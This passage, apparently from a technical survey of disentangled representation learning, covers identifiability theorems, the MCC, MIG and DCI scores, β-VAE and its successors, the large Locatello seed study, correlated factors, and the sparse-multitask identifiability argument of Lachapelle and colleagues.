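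*I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that the guarantee also requires an infinitely flexible generative model, an encoder that can express the true distribution of the factors given an image, infinite data, and training that reaches the global optimum. Most statistical theory shares these idealisations, but the assumptions about the world are more worrying. Video is probably the best case, because it comes with a time index to serve as the auxiliary variable and the theory covers many kinds of change over time. For photographs with class labels, the factors would have to be independent within each class, but forks and knives still appear together in pictures labelled "kitchen". The label also has to change the distribution of every factor. If cameras are tilted equally often in kitchens and bedrooms, the labels do not help recover tilt.

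Text poses an additional problem because words are discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues' original paper included a theorem for discrete observations, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data.

### Restricting how the factors can be mixed

The other way to make the factors identifiable is to allow fewer mixing functions. Allowing only matrices is restrictive enough, but too restrictive for images, and a slightly looser rule is hard to find. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the mixing function must preserve all lengths and angles at every point, and there are as many observed variables as factors, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Other researchers have proved identifiability for piecewise linear functions, and Moran and colleagues have proved it for decoders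 in which each observed feature depends on few factors.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) uses a restriction called functional orthogonality, which allows many nonlinear functions and does not require independent factors. The paper's theorem has two main assumptions and also requires the mixing function to be invertible and very smooth.

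- Each factor changes the observation in its own direction. List how much every pixel changes when one factor increases slightly, do the same for another factor, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sum must be zero at every point. A further clause limits how these directions may turn when several factors change together: any turning must already be visible when the factors change one at a time.
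- All combinations of factor values occur. Each factor varies within a bounded range, and the values of the others never put part of that range out of reach. Some combinations may be rare.

Under these assumptions the observations determine the factors up to order and an invertible change of each coordinate.

The first assumption rules out the warped coordinates used in the impossibility proof. Suppose the observation is the pair (position, hue), so the two factors change it in perpendicular directions. At the point where the warped coordinates are (0.76, 0.76), increasing each one separately changes the observation in directions about 117 degrees apart, so a method that requires right angles would reject these coordinates.

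An example from the paper shows that right angles alone are not enough. We can describe a ball's position on a rectangular field by its distances along and across the field, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both pairs of coordinates meet at right angles. But the ball can be very far from the centre only in the directions of the corners, so the second description violates the assumption about combinations. The choice depends on the field's shape. If the field were a slice of a ring, distance and direction would satisfy both assumptions, and the theorem would select them.

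Simon and colleagues tested the theorem by training 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that learn a probability distribution, on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Models with and without a penalty for departing from right angles fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty recovered the factors reliably. They did about as well when the factors were dependent as when they were independent. This is good evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for photographs.

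Some pairs of visual factors satisfy the first assumption. If a white square on a black background moves right, it gains white pixels along its right edge and loses them along its left edge. If it grows, it gains pixels along both. When the two changes are multiplied pixel by pixel and summed, the products cancel, so position and size are orthogonal. But a brighter lamp lightens a block and the table under it, while lighter paint lightens only the block. Both changes brighten the same block pixels, so lamp and paint are not orthogonal, although most people would call them separate factors. Simon and colleagues reply that orthogonality is part of what they mean by a concept, not a property to verify in a dataset. The theorem still holds under that definition, but a builder who wants separate coordinates for paint and lamp would need another method.

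The second assumption is easier to accept in principle than to meet in a dataset. Simon and colleagues argue that altitude and temperature satisfy it because a heated room can stand on a high mountain. But ten factors with only ten levels each have ten billion combinations. Some factors also exist only when others have certain values. For example, a picture has a hat colour only if it contains a hat. Invertibility, which nearly all of these theorems need, fails whenever one object hides another, because the picture no longer determines the hidden object's position. The first assumption has no direct meaning for text because words don't change by small amounts. Researchers could apply it to a language model's continuous activations instead, but they would have to justify it again there.

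### Runs that agree with each other

Two training runs of the same model can be compared even when nobody knows the true factors of a real dataset, but matching representations do not by themselves show that the model has recovered those factors. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes consistency between runs from recovery of the true factors. A representation is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation (such as a rotation) and a small error ε. It is structurally identifiable if every such run produces the true factors, again up to a simple transformation and a small error.

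Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because runs that all match the truth also match each other. The converse is false, because a method that always outputs the sum and the difference of position and hue would produce runs that agree perfectly but are all entangled. Disagreement between well-trained runs is therefore evidence that the method does not determine the factors, but agreement is only weak evidence that it does.

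For runs to agree up to a rotation, Nelson and colleagues assume that the model's final outputs are determined and that the part of the network after the representation changes distances only slightly. Linear ICA can then remove most of the rotation if the coordinates are suitably non-Gaussian. To recover the true factors, they also assume that the factors are independent, that the process that generated the data from them barely distorts distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. A user can measure some properties of the network, but not how much the unknown data-generating process distorts distances.

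They also measured how closely independently trained models agree. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the width of the representation when the alignment could only reorder coordinates and flip signs. It fell to 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. ICA, which aligns the models without comparing them, reduced the mismatch to 0.202, about a quarter of the gain from the best rotation. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, ICA achieved up to 59% of that gain. So retrained models match considerably better after a linear map than coordinate by coordinate, which is a problem for interpreting single coordinates.

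Nelson and colleagues then applied ICA to a large model of cell images and predicted which cells had undergone a genetic change, testing on plates of cells that were not used to train the classifier. For changes to the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original coordinates, 0.679 with rescaled coordinates in a random rotation, and 0.705 with ICA. The classifiers also relied mostly on fewer coordinates after ICA, which fits the argument that the right axes make a task sparser. But this doesn't establish that the axes are the true biological factors.

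### Scoring recovery when the factors are known

To score recovery directly, researchers use data whose factors they know, usually because a program rendered the images. Three scores are common.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) starts from a table of correlations between true factors and learned coordinates. Suppose the table is as follows.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.20 | −0.90 |
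| Hue | 0.80 | 0.30 |

To compute the MCC, we take the absolute correlations and match each factor with a different coordinate so that their sum is as large as possible. Here position goes with coordinate 2 and hue with coordinate 1, so the MCC is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. The other matching would give 0.25.

Perfect recovery gives an MCC of 1, but complete failure does not give 0. If two independent factors with equal variance are mixed at 45 degrees, each coordinate has a correlation of 1/√2 with each factor, so every entry in the table is about 0.71, and so is the MCC. With four factors mixed equally, the MCC would be 0.5. An MCC of 0.7 is therefore no better than full entanglement for two factors, but far better than full entanglement for a hundred.

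Correlated factors inflate the score further. If position and hue have a correlation of 0.9, a representation that contains their sum twice has an MCC of 0.97, even though it doesn't separate the two factors at all. Ordinary correlation can also give a successful recovery a low score. Some of the theorems guarantee recovery of only a factor's square, and a factor that is symmetric around zero has no correlation with its square.

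The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed, replaces correlation with mutual information, the number of bits that a coordinate reveals about a factor. For each factor, take the most informative coordinate, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify it. The MIG is the average over the K factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best coordinate; zₖ) − I(second-best coordinate; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

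A factor with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits. If the most informative coordinate carries 2.4 bits about the factor and the next carries 0.6 bits, the factor's gap is (2.4 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.6. Locatello and colleagues estimated this information from 10,000 images, dividing each coordinate into 20 bins.

Eastwood and Williams proposed the DCI scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A researcher trains a predictor for each factor, typically a set of decision trees, and records how important each coordinate is to the prediction. To score one coordinate's disentanglement, the researcher converts its importances for the different factors into shares that sum to 1. The score is 1 minus the entropy of those shares, with the entropy scaled so that equal shares score 0. With two factors, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.53. The final disentanglement score is the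 average over coordinates, weighted by their importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, using its shares across coordinates. Informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

These scores can differ sharply for the same representation. Suppose position takes the values 0 to 3 and hue the values 0 to 4, all equally likely. A representation could encode both in one coordinate, as 5 × position + hue, and fill the other coordinate with noise. The table compares the ideal scores for this encoding with those for full separation and for a 45-degree mixture of the two factors after scaling them to equal variance.

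| Representation | MCC | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factors mixed at 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both factors in one coordinate | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The MIG is perfect in the last row because it measures only whether each factor has one clear best coordinate, even if both factors share it. Sharing a coordinate is a serious failure for a sparse model, since a predictor of position would have to use a coordinate that also changes with hue. A high MIG is therefore not sufficient without a high DCI disentanglement score.

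Simon and colleagues reported both scores when they tested whether orthogonal decoder directions help VAEs. Earlier theory had shown that the separate bell curves in an ordinary VAE's code push the decoder towards such directions. In a β-VAE, which gives the prior term in the loss a larger weight, they replaced the separate bell curves with a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the model unchanged. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes with known factors, the average DCI disentanglement over ten runs fell from 0.53 to 0.18 and the MIG from 0.23 to 0.06. The original scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.18, so a single run could have given a very different result.

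## Learning factors from unlabeled data alone

The impossibility theorem does not rule out a training method that happens to favor the true factors. From 2017, researchers tried to create such a method by changing the VAE's loss. Some results were striking, but a large 2019 study found that they depended heavily on chance and that the good runs could not be identified without labels.

### The β-VAE objective

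Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put a weight on one term of the VAE's loss. For each image x, training minimises

E[−log p(x|z)] + β Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ|x) ‖ p(zⱼ))

- E[−log p(x|z)] is the reconstruction error, which is small when the decoder, given the code z, assigns the real image a high probability p(x|z).
- KL(q(zⱼ|x) ‖ p(zⱼ)) measures how far the encoder's bell curve for coordinate j lies from the prior. It is the quantity ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) from the ordinary VAE.
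- β sets how much the second term counts. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE.

Higgins and colleagues derived this loss from a constrained optimization problem, in which the model reconstructs images as well as possible while keeping the KL terms below a fixed limit. The coefficient β is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe each coordinate as a noisy channel that sends μ with noise of standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.1 and the codes for the whole dataset have a variance of 1, the KL term averages −log 0.1, or about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits). Setting β = 4 raises this penalty to 9.2 nats, so training keeps the coordinate in use only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than that.

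Raising β adds noise to the code and can remove factors from it, as a simple case shows. Suppose the decoder is linear, each factor changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others, and the reconstruction error is half the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The best code keeps a factor only if the variance it causes in the image, summed over the pixels, is greater than β. The noise on a kept factor's coordinate has a variance of β divided by that sum. If position causes a variance of 9 and lamp brightness a variance of 2, then β = 1 keeps both, with noise variances of 0.11 and 0.5. At β = 4, the noise variance for position rises to 0.44 and the code drops brightness.

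Burgess and colleagues saw the same pattern in dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes on black. They gave the model the true factors, learned the noise on each one during training, and slowly raised the total information allowed from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model kept only the shape's position. It began to keep the size at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. The experiment shows which factors a limited code keeps, but it can't show whether an encoder would separate them, because they were separate from the start.

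The lamp's coordinate in the linear example has undergone posterior collapse. It has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, which matches the prior, so it carries no information and does not affect the decoder's output. Collapse is harmless, even useful, when a model has ten coordinates and the data have five factors. It is harmful when it removes a factor that a later task needs, and the loss does not measure usefulness for later tasks. A small tumour changes far fewer pixels than a shift of the whole scan, so a high β would remove the tumour factor first.

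Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. Single coordinates controlled the direction a face was turned, its expression or its hairstyle. For chairs, one coordinate controlled the style of the legs, which nobody had labelled. But the right β differed fifty-fold between datasets, and higher values blurred the reconstructions. They warned that the likelihood of the data is a poor guide to disentanglement, and proposed choosing β by looking at the pictures or by using a score computed from labelled data.

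### Penalising dependence between coordinates

Averaged over a dataset, the KL term is a sum of three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is the information the code carries about the image. TC(z), the total correlation, measures how far the coordinates are from being independent across the whole dataset. The last term compares each coordinate's overall distribution with the prior. Raising β penalises all three, including I(x; z), the information the decoder uses to reconstruct the image.

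FactorVAE and β-TCVAE therefore put the extra weight on the total correlation alone. It is zero if the coordinates are independent, and 0.83 nats for two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.9. It is hard to estimate for a code with an unknown distribution. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) estimates it for FactorVAE by shuffling each coordinate separately among the images in a batch, which breaks any dependence between coordinates, and then training a second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. The network's estimated odds give the total correlation. β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, instead applies a formula to each batch, which avoids the second network but gives a biased estimate.

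DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, penalises the covariance matrix C of the codes instead:

λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

Version I computes the covariance C from the encoder's means, and version II computes it from the sampled codes. The penalty takes little compute, but covariance, like correlation, can miss nonlinear dependence.

None of these penalties rules out a rotation of independent Gaussian factors, because the rotated factors are also independent. Kim and Mnih therefore call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. If the true factors depend on each other, it is not necessary either.

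### Why VAEs sometimes find the factors anyway

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found that a variational autoencoder's loss depends on how the latent code is rotated, even though the data give no reason to prefer one rotation of a standard Gaussian code to another. This happens because the encoder, for convenience, outputs one variance per coordinate, so it can only add noise that is independent between coordinates.

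In their example, a decoder turns a code (x, y) into three pixels with the values 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the code then adds

(4² + 3² + 5²)σₓ² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σᵧ² = 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ²

to the squared error. The KL term limits how much noise the code can have, roughly by fixing the product of σₓ and σᵧ. The best choice is to put little noise on x, which matters a great deal, and more on y. If the product is one unit, the lowest possible error is 24.5. Turning the code by 45 degrees changes the two coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest error rises to 52.4 because neither coordinate can take much noise cheaply.

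The error is lowest, at about 23.2, when the code is turned by about 5 degrees from the original coordinates, because the two coordinates then change the pixels in exactly perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) would give the same directions. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues prove that the noise favours perpendicular directions around each image.

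A VAE therefore tends to find the factors when they change the image in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. If the amounts are equal, as they may be for the horizontal and vertical position of a dot, every rotation in the linear calculation gives the same error, and the VAE no longer tends to find the factors.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the encoder tilt its noise. On dSprites, the β-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33, on a scale similar to the MIG's. The score fell to 0.12 with tilted noise, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with no noise at all. The later experiment by Simon and colleagues on 3DShapes agrees with this result. The evidence for the mechanism is good, but 0.33 is still a low score.

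### The 12,000-model study

By 2019, each new method came with a paper in which it beat the earlier ones. Locatello and colleagues compared six of them, using the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates throughout: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, in which Burgess and colleagues let the information in the code grow during training. They trained each method on seven datasets with known factors, at six regularisation strengths chosen in advance. For each combination they used 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights, among other things. This produced 12,600 models.

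The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. No method was consistently best, and a run with a bad strength and a good seed often beat one with a good strength and a bad seed. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that other strengths might have helped some methods, but the differences between seeds would have remained. An improvement reported from the best of a few runs could easily have been due to luck.

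Strengthening the penalties did generally reduce the total correlation of the sampled codes, as intended. But people normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose, except with DIP-VAE-I, which penalises their covariance directly. Noise can hide dependence in the samples. Suppose one coordinate records position accurately and another, nearly collapsed, has a mean of 0.1 × position and a noise variance close to 1. Their correlation is about 0.1 in the samples and exactly 1 in the means.

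Bad runs would matter less if a practitioner could recognise and discard them. In supervised learning, a practitioner can do this by checking accuracy on held-out data. The MCC, MIG and DCI scores are unavailable without labels because they compare the representation with the true factors. Someone with enough labels to compute these scores could use those labels in training instead. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction error, the KL term, the total loss or the total correlation, none of which needs labels, could be used instead. None of them tracked the disentanglement scores consistently.

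They also tried choosing settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another dataset. They picked the method and strength with the highest score for one seed, trained with a different seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting scored at least as high as the random model.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
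|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The bottom right cell is closest to practice, where the data are new and nobody knows which score matters. In that case, choosing carefully was hardly better than choosing at random. Even the 80.7% result doesn't solve the problem of how to choose a seed.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement reduces the number of labels that a later task needs. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably raise this ratio. In the simulation by Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, the lasso needed far fewer examples, but it was given the true factors, and the models in Locatello's study rarely came close to the true factors of their data. The ratio can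 also be higher for a worse representation. One with accuracies of 30% and 40% gets 0.75, while one with 60% and 90% gets 0.67. The study gives no evidence that these VAEs save labels, but representations that really are disentangled still might.

### When the true factors are correlated

The datasets in that study varied their factors independently. Real factors are often correlated, as height and foot length are. If a model has one coordinate for height and another for foot length, and draws them independently, it will generate many tall people with tiny feet, who don't appear in the data. One coordinate for overall size and another for foot length relative to height would fit the data better.

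Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove this in general. If the true factors are dependent, the prior treats the coordinates as independent, and a smooth invertible map can turn the factors' distribution into the prior, then only an entangled model can reach the best possible likelihood. This is worse for disentanglement than the impossibility theorem, where the disentangled model has the same likelihood as the entangled ones.

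They then trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without any supervision, on datasets where they had correlated one pair of factors. In 3DShapes (also known as Shapes3D), they made larger objects tend to appear with larger viewing angles. The table compares the correlated pair's entanglement score with the median for the other pairs. A higher score means more entanglement.

| Correlation | Size and viewing angle | Other pairs |
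|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The effect was smaller on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13 at the strongest correlation) and on MPI3D, a set of robot arm images (0.20 against 0.16). Disentanglement scores averaged over all the factors did not reveal the problem, because one bad pair among many good ones barely changes the average.

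A sparse model can go wrong if even one pair of factors is mixed together. If one coordinate encodes both size and viewing angle, a rule about size that uses only that coordinate will also respond to viewing angle. If the second factor were a person's sex or race, the rule would be unfair, and its short list of inputs would not show this.

The damage is partly reversible. Träuble and colleagues used only 100 labelled images to fit a linear map from the two entangled coordinates to the two factors, which cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the medium one. The linear map failed in some cases, such as when a factor had no natural order, like colour names, or when the correlation had spread over more than two coordinates. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better, but such pairs are a form of supervision.

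### What later methods achieved

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) added stronger preferences by allowing each coordinate only ten learned values and heavily penalising large network weights. The model has to encode every image by combining these few values, which makes it easier for the decoder to give each value a constant meaning. Modularity, which is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one factor, averaged 0.76 over four datasets, against 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.40 for a plain autoencoder. Without the weight penalty, it fell to 0.63. Hsu and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why the method works so well, and they worry that it suits the benchmarks too closely, since the factors there also take a limited set of values.

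Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, combined quantization with two other penalties, one for dependence between the coordinates and one for cases where changing one coordinate alters the effect of another on the image. The average DCI disentanglement score rose to 0.64, from 0.55 for quantization alone and 0.44 for β-TCVAE. They tuned each method separately on each dataset and reported the checkpoint with the best modularity from each run. Measuring modularity requires the true factors, so these scores still depend on labels for selection, and a user without labels should expect lower scores.

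Larger image generators have since raised the scores much further. Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, don't naturally produce a short list of factors, so researchers attach an encoder whose outputs steer the generator. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (Jun, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds a training rule, Dynamic Gaussian Anchoring (DyGA), meant to draw clear boundaries between attributes and keep the latent units independent. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to learn the direction in which to move random noise so that it becomes an image's code. An encoder describes each image with 20 vectors, called tokens. The model divides the predicted movement at each place in the image among the tokens, and a penalty discourages their shares from overlapping.

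Chi and colleagues report these DCI disentanglement scores.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| DyGA (diffusion) | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Flow matching | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

On Shapes3D the standard deviation also fell, from 0.10 for FactorVAE to 0.03 for flow matching, so picking the right run matters less there than it did in 2019. The flow-matching representation kept 89% of its accuracy on Shapes3D when labelled examples fell from 10,000 to 100, compared with 73% for an early diffusion method. Locatello and colleagues used the same kind of ratio, which has the same weakness here.

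The gain for someone building a sparse model is smaller than the table's scores imply. A token is a vector, so even a rule that uses one factor may need many weights. Chi and colleagues compress high-dimensional representations with PCA before scoring them. A representation can also score well on disentanglement when several tokens share a factor. On MPI3D-toy, raising the number of tokens from 10 to 30 increased disentanglement from 0.65 to 0.76 but lowered completeness, which measures whether each factor is encoded in one place, from 0.61 to 0.57.

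These datasets also contain few factors, which vary independently. On photographs of celebrities, flow matching scored higher than FactorVAE (0.91 against 0.14) on a measure of how clearly single coordinates match labelled attributes, but the labels don't cover everything that varies in a face. Work on sequences has mostly aimed at a coarser split. For example, *DiffSDA* (2025) uses diffusion to separate what stays constant in a sequence from what changes, and notes that earlier models were often tested only on toy datasets.

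### Noticing failure without labels

Some failures are visible in the reconstructions. If the lamp dims in the photographs but not in the decoder's copies, the code has lost the lamp's brightness. The average KL term of each coordinate shows how many have collapsed, though some of those may be coordinates the model didn't need. Neither check detects entanglement, because a rotated code can reconstruct the images just as well.

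Entanglement is easier to see in a traversal, a row of pictures in which one coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. If the block moves and changes colour together, the coordinate is mixing two factors. But a traversal starts from one image, and the coordinate may behave differently when starting from another. Entanglement is harder to spot when the factors are correlated. In the models of Träuble and colleagues, one coordinate typically changed size and viewing angle together, following their correlation, and the other made small adjustments away from it. An observer who expects large objects to appear at large angles could mistake the first coordinate for a single factor.

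Correlations between the encoder's means are worth computing because training on samples can hide them. A correlation may mean that two coordinates share a factor or that two true factors are correlated. Finding none doesn't show that the code has separated the factors, since a rotated code may also have uncorrelated means.

Retraining with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that the model has separated the factors, especially when correlations in the data favour one particular mixture of them.

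One can also measure how far the decoder's directions are from perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues found that, among repeated β-VAE runs on dSprites, those with directions closest to perpendicular had the best disentanglement scores. The measure could therefore be used to choose between runs, but it would lead to the wrong choice wherever the true factors overlap in the image, as lamp brightness and paint do.

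A hundred labelled images can be more informative than any of these checks if they include combinations that are rare in the data, such as large objects at small angles, but they only test the factors that were labelled.

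## Learning factors from many tasks that each need only a few

A hundred images labelled with their true factors can show that a representation is entangled, but few real datasets have these labels. Answers to ordinary questions, such as "is there a large object on the left?", are easier to collect. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle and colleagues prove that such answers can be enough to separate the factors if there are many questions and each depends on only a few factors. Sparse predictors work best on factors that are already separate, but under the theorem's conditions, they also help to separate them.

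### The setting of the theorem

All the tasks share one encoder, which turns an image into m numbers, where m is the number of true factors. Each task has its own linear predictor on top of the encoder. The labels of one task might follow the rule

label = 2 × position − 0.5 × hue + noise

while another task uses other factors and other weights. The learner sees the images and the labels, but not the factors or the rules.

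Theorem 3.1 describes an ideal training procedure with two levels.

1. For a given encoder, fit each task's predictor as well as possible, using at most as many nonzero weights as that task's true rule has.
2. Choose the encoder whose predictors have the lowest average error over infinitely many tasks, with unlimited data for each.

Under the theorem's assumptions, every encoder that reaches the minimum is disentangled, up to reordering and rescaling. The factors may depend on each other, which the assumptions of most theorems for unlabelled data rule out. The image also doesn't have to be an invertible function of the factors, so the encoder can leave out information that no task needs.

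### Accurate predictions leave only a matrix

The true factors and the true rules together predict as well as the label noise allows, and they respect the limits on nonzero weights. The best encoder must therefore predict equally well. Suppose there are two factors and two tasks, whose labels without noise are

y₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and y₂ = z₁ − z₂

Solving for the factors gives z₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/3 and z₂ = (y₁ − 2y₂)/3. A network that predicts both labels perfectly computes each one as a weighted sum of its learned coordinates. The true factors must therefore be weighted sums of those coordinates, so the learned representation is linearly equivalent to the true one. The warped coordinates from the impossibility proof are ruled out because no weighted sum of them gives the position.

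With m factors, the argument holds only if there are m tasks whose lists of weights are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. The factors must also vary separately to some extent. If hue were an exact multiple of position in every image, it would be impossible to separate the two using any task, but a correlation of 0.99 is acceptable when data are unlimited.

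Nothing so far has used sparsity. Training on varied tasks with ordinary linear predictors gets this far, and the remaining problem is the matrix.

### Sparsity removes the matrix

Let M be the inverse of the mixing matrix L, so that z = Mu converts the learned coordinates u back into the true factors z. A task with weights w on the true factors has weights wM on the learned coordinates, so its weight on coordinate j is the sum of wᵢMᵢⱼ over the factors i that the task uses. This sum is zero if all those Mᵢⱼ are zero. Otherwise it is zero only if the terms cancel, which has probability zero because the theorem assumes that the weights vary enough between tasks.

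A task therefore uses coordinate j whenever it uses a factor whose formula contains coordinate j. Because M is invertible, we can number the coordinates so that each factor's formula contains the coordinate with the same number. A task with three factors then uses the three coordinates with matching numbers, and it cannot use any others without exceeding the limit.

Now suppose that the formula for factor 2 also contained coordinate 1. A task that used factor 2 but not factor 1 would then also need a weight on coordinate 1, which would put it over its limit. Because such tasks exist, that entry of M must be zero. If, for every pair of factors, each factor appears without the other in some task, then M can only reorder and rescale.

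### Which sets of tasks are enough

The table uses an example with three factors and two collections of tasks. It lists what the argument requires and which tasks in each collection supply it. Each set in braces is one task's support.

| Needed: a task that uses | but not | Tasks {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} | Tasks {1,2}, {3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor 1 | factor 2 | {1,3} | none |
| factor 1 | factor 3 | {1,2} | {1,2} |
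| factor 2 | factor 1 | {2,3} | none |
| factor 2 | factor 3 | {1,2} | {1,2} |
| factor 3 | factor 1 | {2,3} | {3} |
| factor 3 | factor 2 | {1,3} | {3} |

The factor sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} meet every requirement, although no task uses only one factor. If the sets are instead {1,2} and {3}, factor 3 gets its own coordinate but factors 1 and 2 can stay mixed. For example, an encoder could output u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₁ − z₂. The rule 3z₁ + z₂ then becomes 2u₁ + u₂, which also has two nonzero weights, so the sparsity limit does not rule out the mixed factors.

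Mixing can also affect only one of two coordinates. If some tasks use position alone and others use position and hue, but none uses hue alone, one coordinate represents only position, while the other can be position + hue. A rule such as 2 × position + 3 × hue still needs two weights in these coordinates.

Lachapelle and colleagues calculate how often random tasks would fail to meet the condition. If each task uses each of m factors independently with probability p, the chance of failure with T tasks is at most

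m(m − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ

With six factors and p = 0.5, 28 tasks bring this below 1%. With a hundred factors and about five used per task, it takes 284 tasks. But the factors that matter in real tasks aren't chosen at random. If shape and size always matter together, they can stay mixed no matter how many tasks there are.

The right supports are still not enough if the weights are too regular. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with exactly three tasks, z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃, and learned coordinates that satisfy

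- z₁ = 3u₁ − u₂ − u₃
- z₂ = −u₁ + u₂ + 3u₃
- z₃ = u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃

Each coordinate mixes all three factors. Yet each of the three tasks needs only two weights, because one term always cancels. For example, z₁ + z₂ equals 2u₁ + 2u₃. The task z₁ + 2z₂ would reveal the mixing because it equals u₁ + u₂ + 5u₃, which needs three weights.

The example also suggests that the theorem's assumption of infinitely many tasks is stronger than necessary. For tasks on factors 1 and 2, one of the three terms cancels only if the weights have the ratio 1:1, 1:3 or 3:1, so four tasks on that pair with different ratios would have ruled out these coordinates. The test is less clear-cut with finite, noisy data, because we have to distinguish a weight that should be exactly zero from one that is just small.

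### The trainable version

Nobody could run the ideal procedure, which would have to try every possible support and know how many factors each task uses. Lachapelle and colleagues replace the limit with an L1 penalty. For each task t, the inner problem is a lasso on the current representation:

ŵₜ = the w that minimises (average error on task t) + λ‖w‖₁

The outer problem is to find the encoder that minimises the average error of these fitted predictors over all tasks. One training step goes as follows.

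1. Take some tasks and pass their images through the current encoder.
2. Fit a separate lasso for each task.
3. Work out how the prediction error would change if the encoder changed slightly, including the effect on the fitted weights.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the error, and repeat.

The third step uses implicit differentiation. The lasso solution satisfies a set of equations. As long as the same weights stay nonzero, differentiating these equations shows how the solution changes with the features, without tracing back through the solver's steps. A coordinate with zero weight in a task receives no correction from that task.

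Although the outer problem contains no penalty, the lasso penalty still affects the encoder because it shrinks the weights the lasso keeps. For example, suppose the task is y = 3z₁, with two uncorrelated factors of variance 1, a λ of 0.3, and a loss of half the mean squared error. On the true factors, the lasso lowers the weight from 3 to 2.7 and leaves a mean squared error of 0.09. On the factors rotated by 45 degrees, it lowers two weights from 2.12 to 1.82 and leaves a mean squared error of 0.18. The encoder can halve this error by undoing the rotation.

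A task that depended on the sum of the two factors would favour the rotated coordinates by the same amount. The true factors have an advantage on average only if tasks that use only one of them are common enough, which is why the assumption of sparse tasks is needed.

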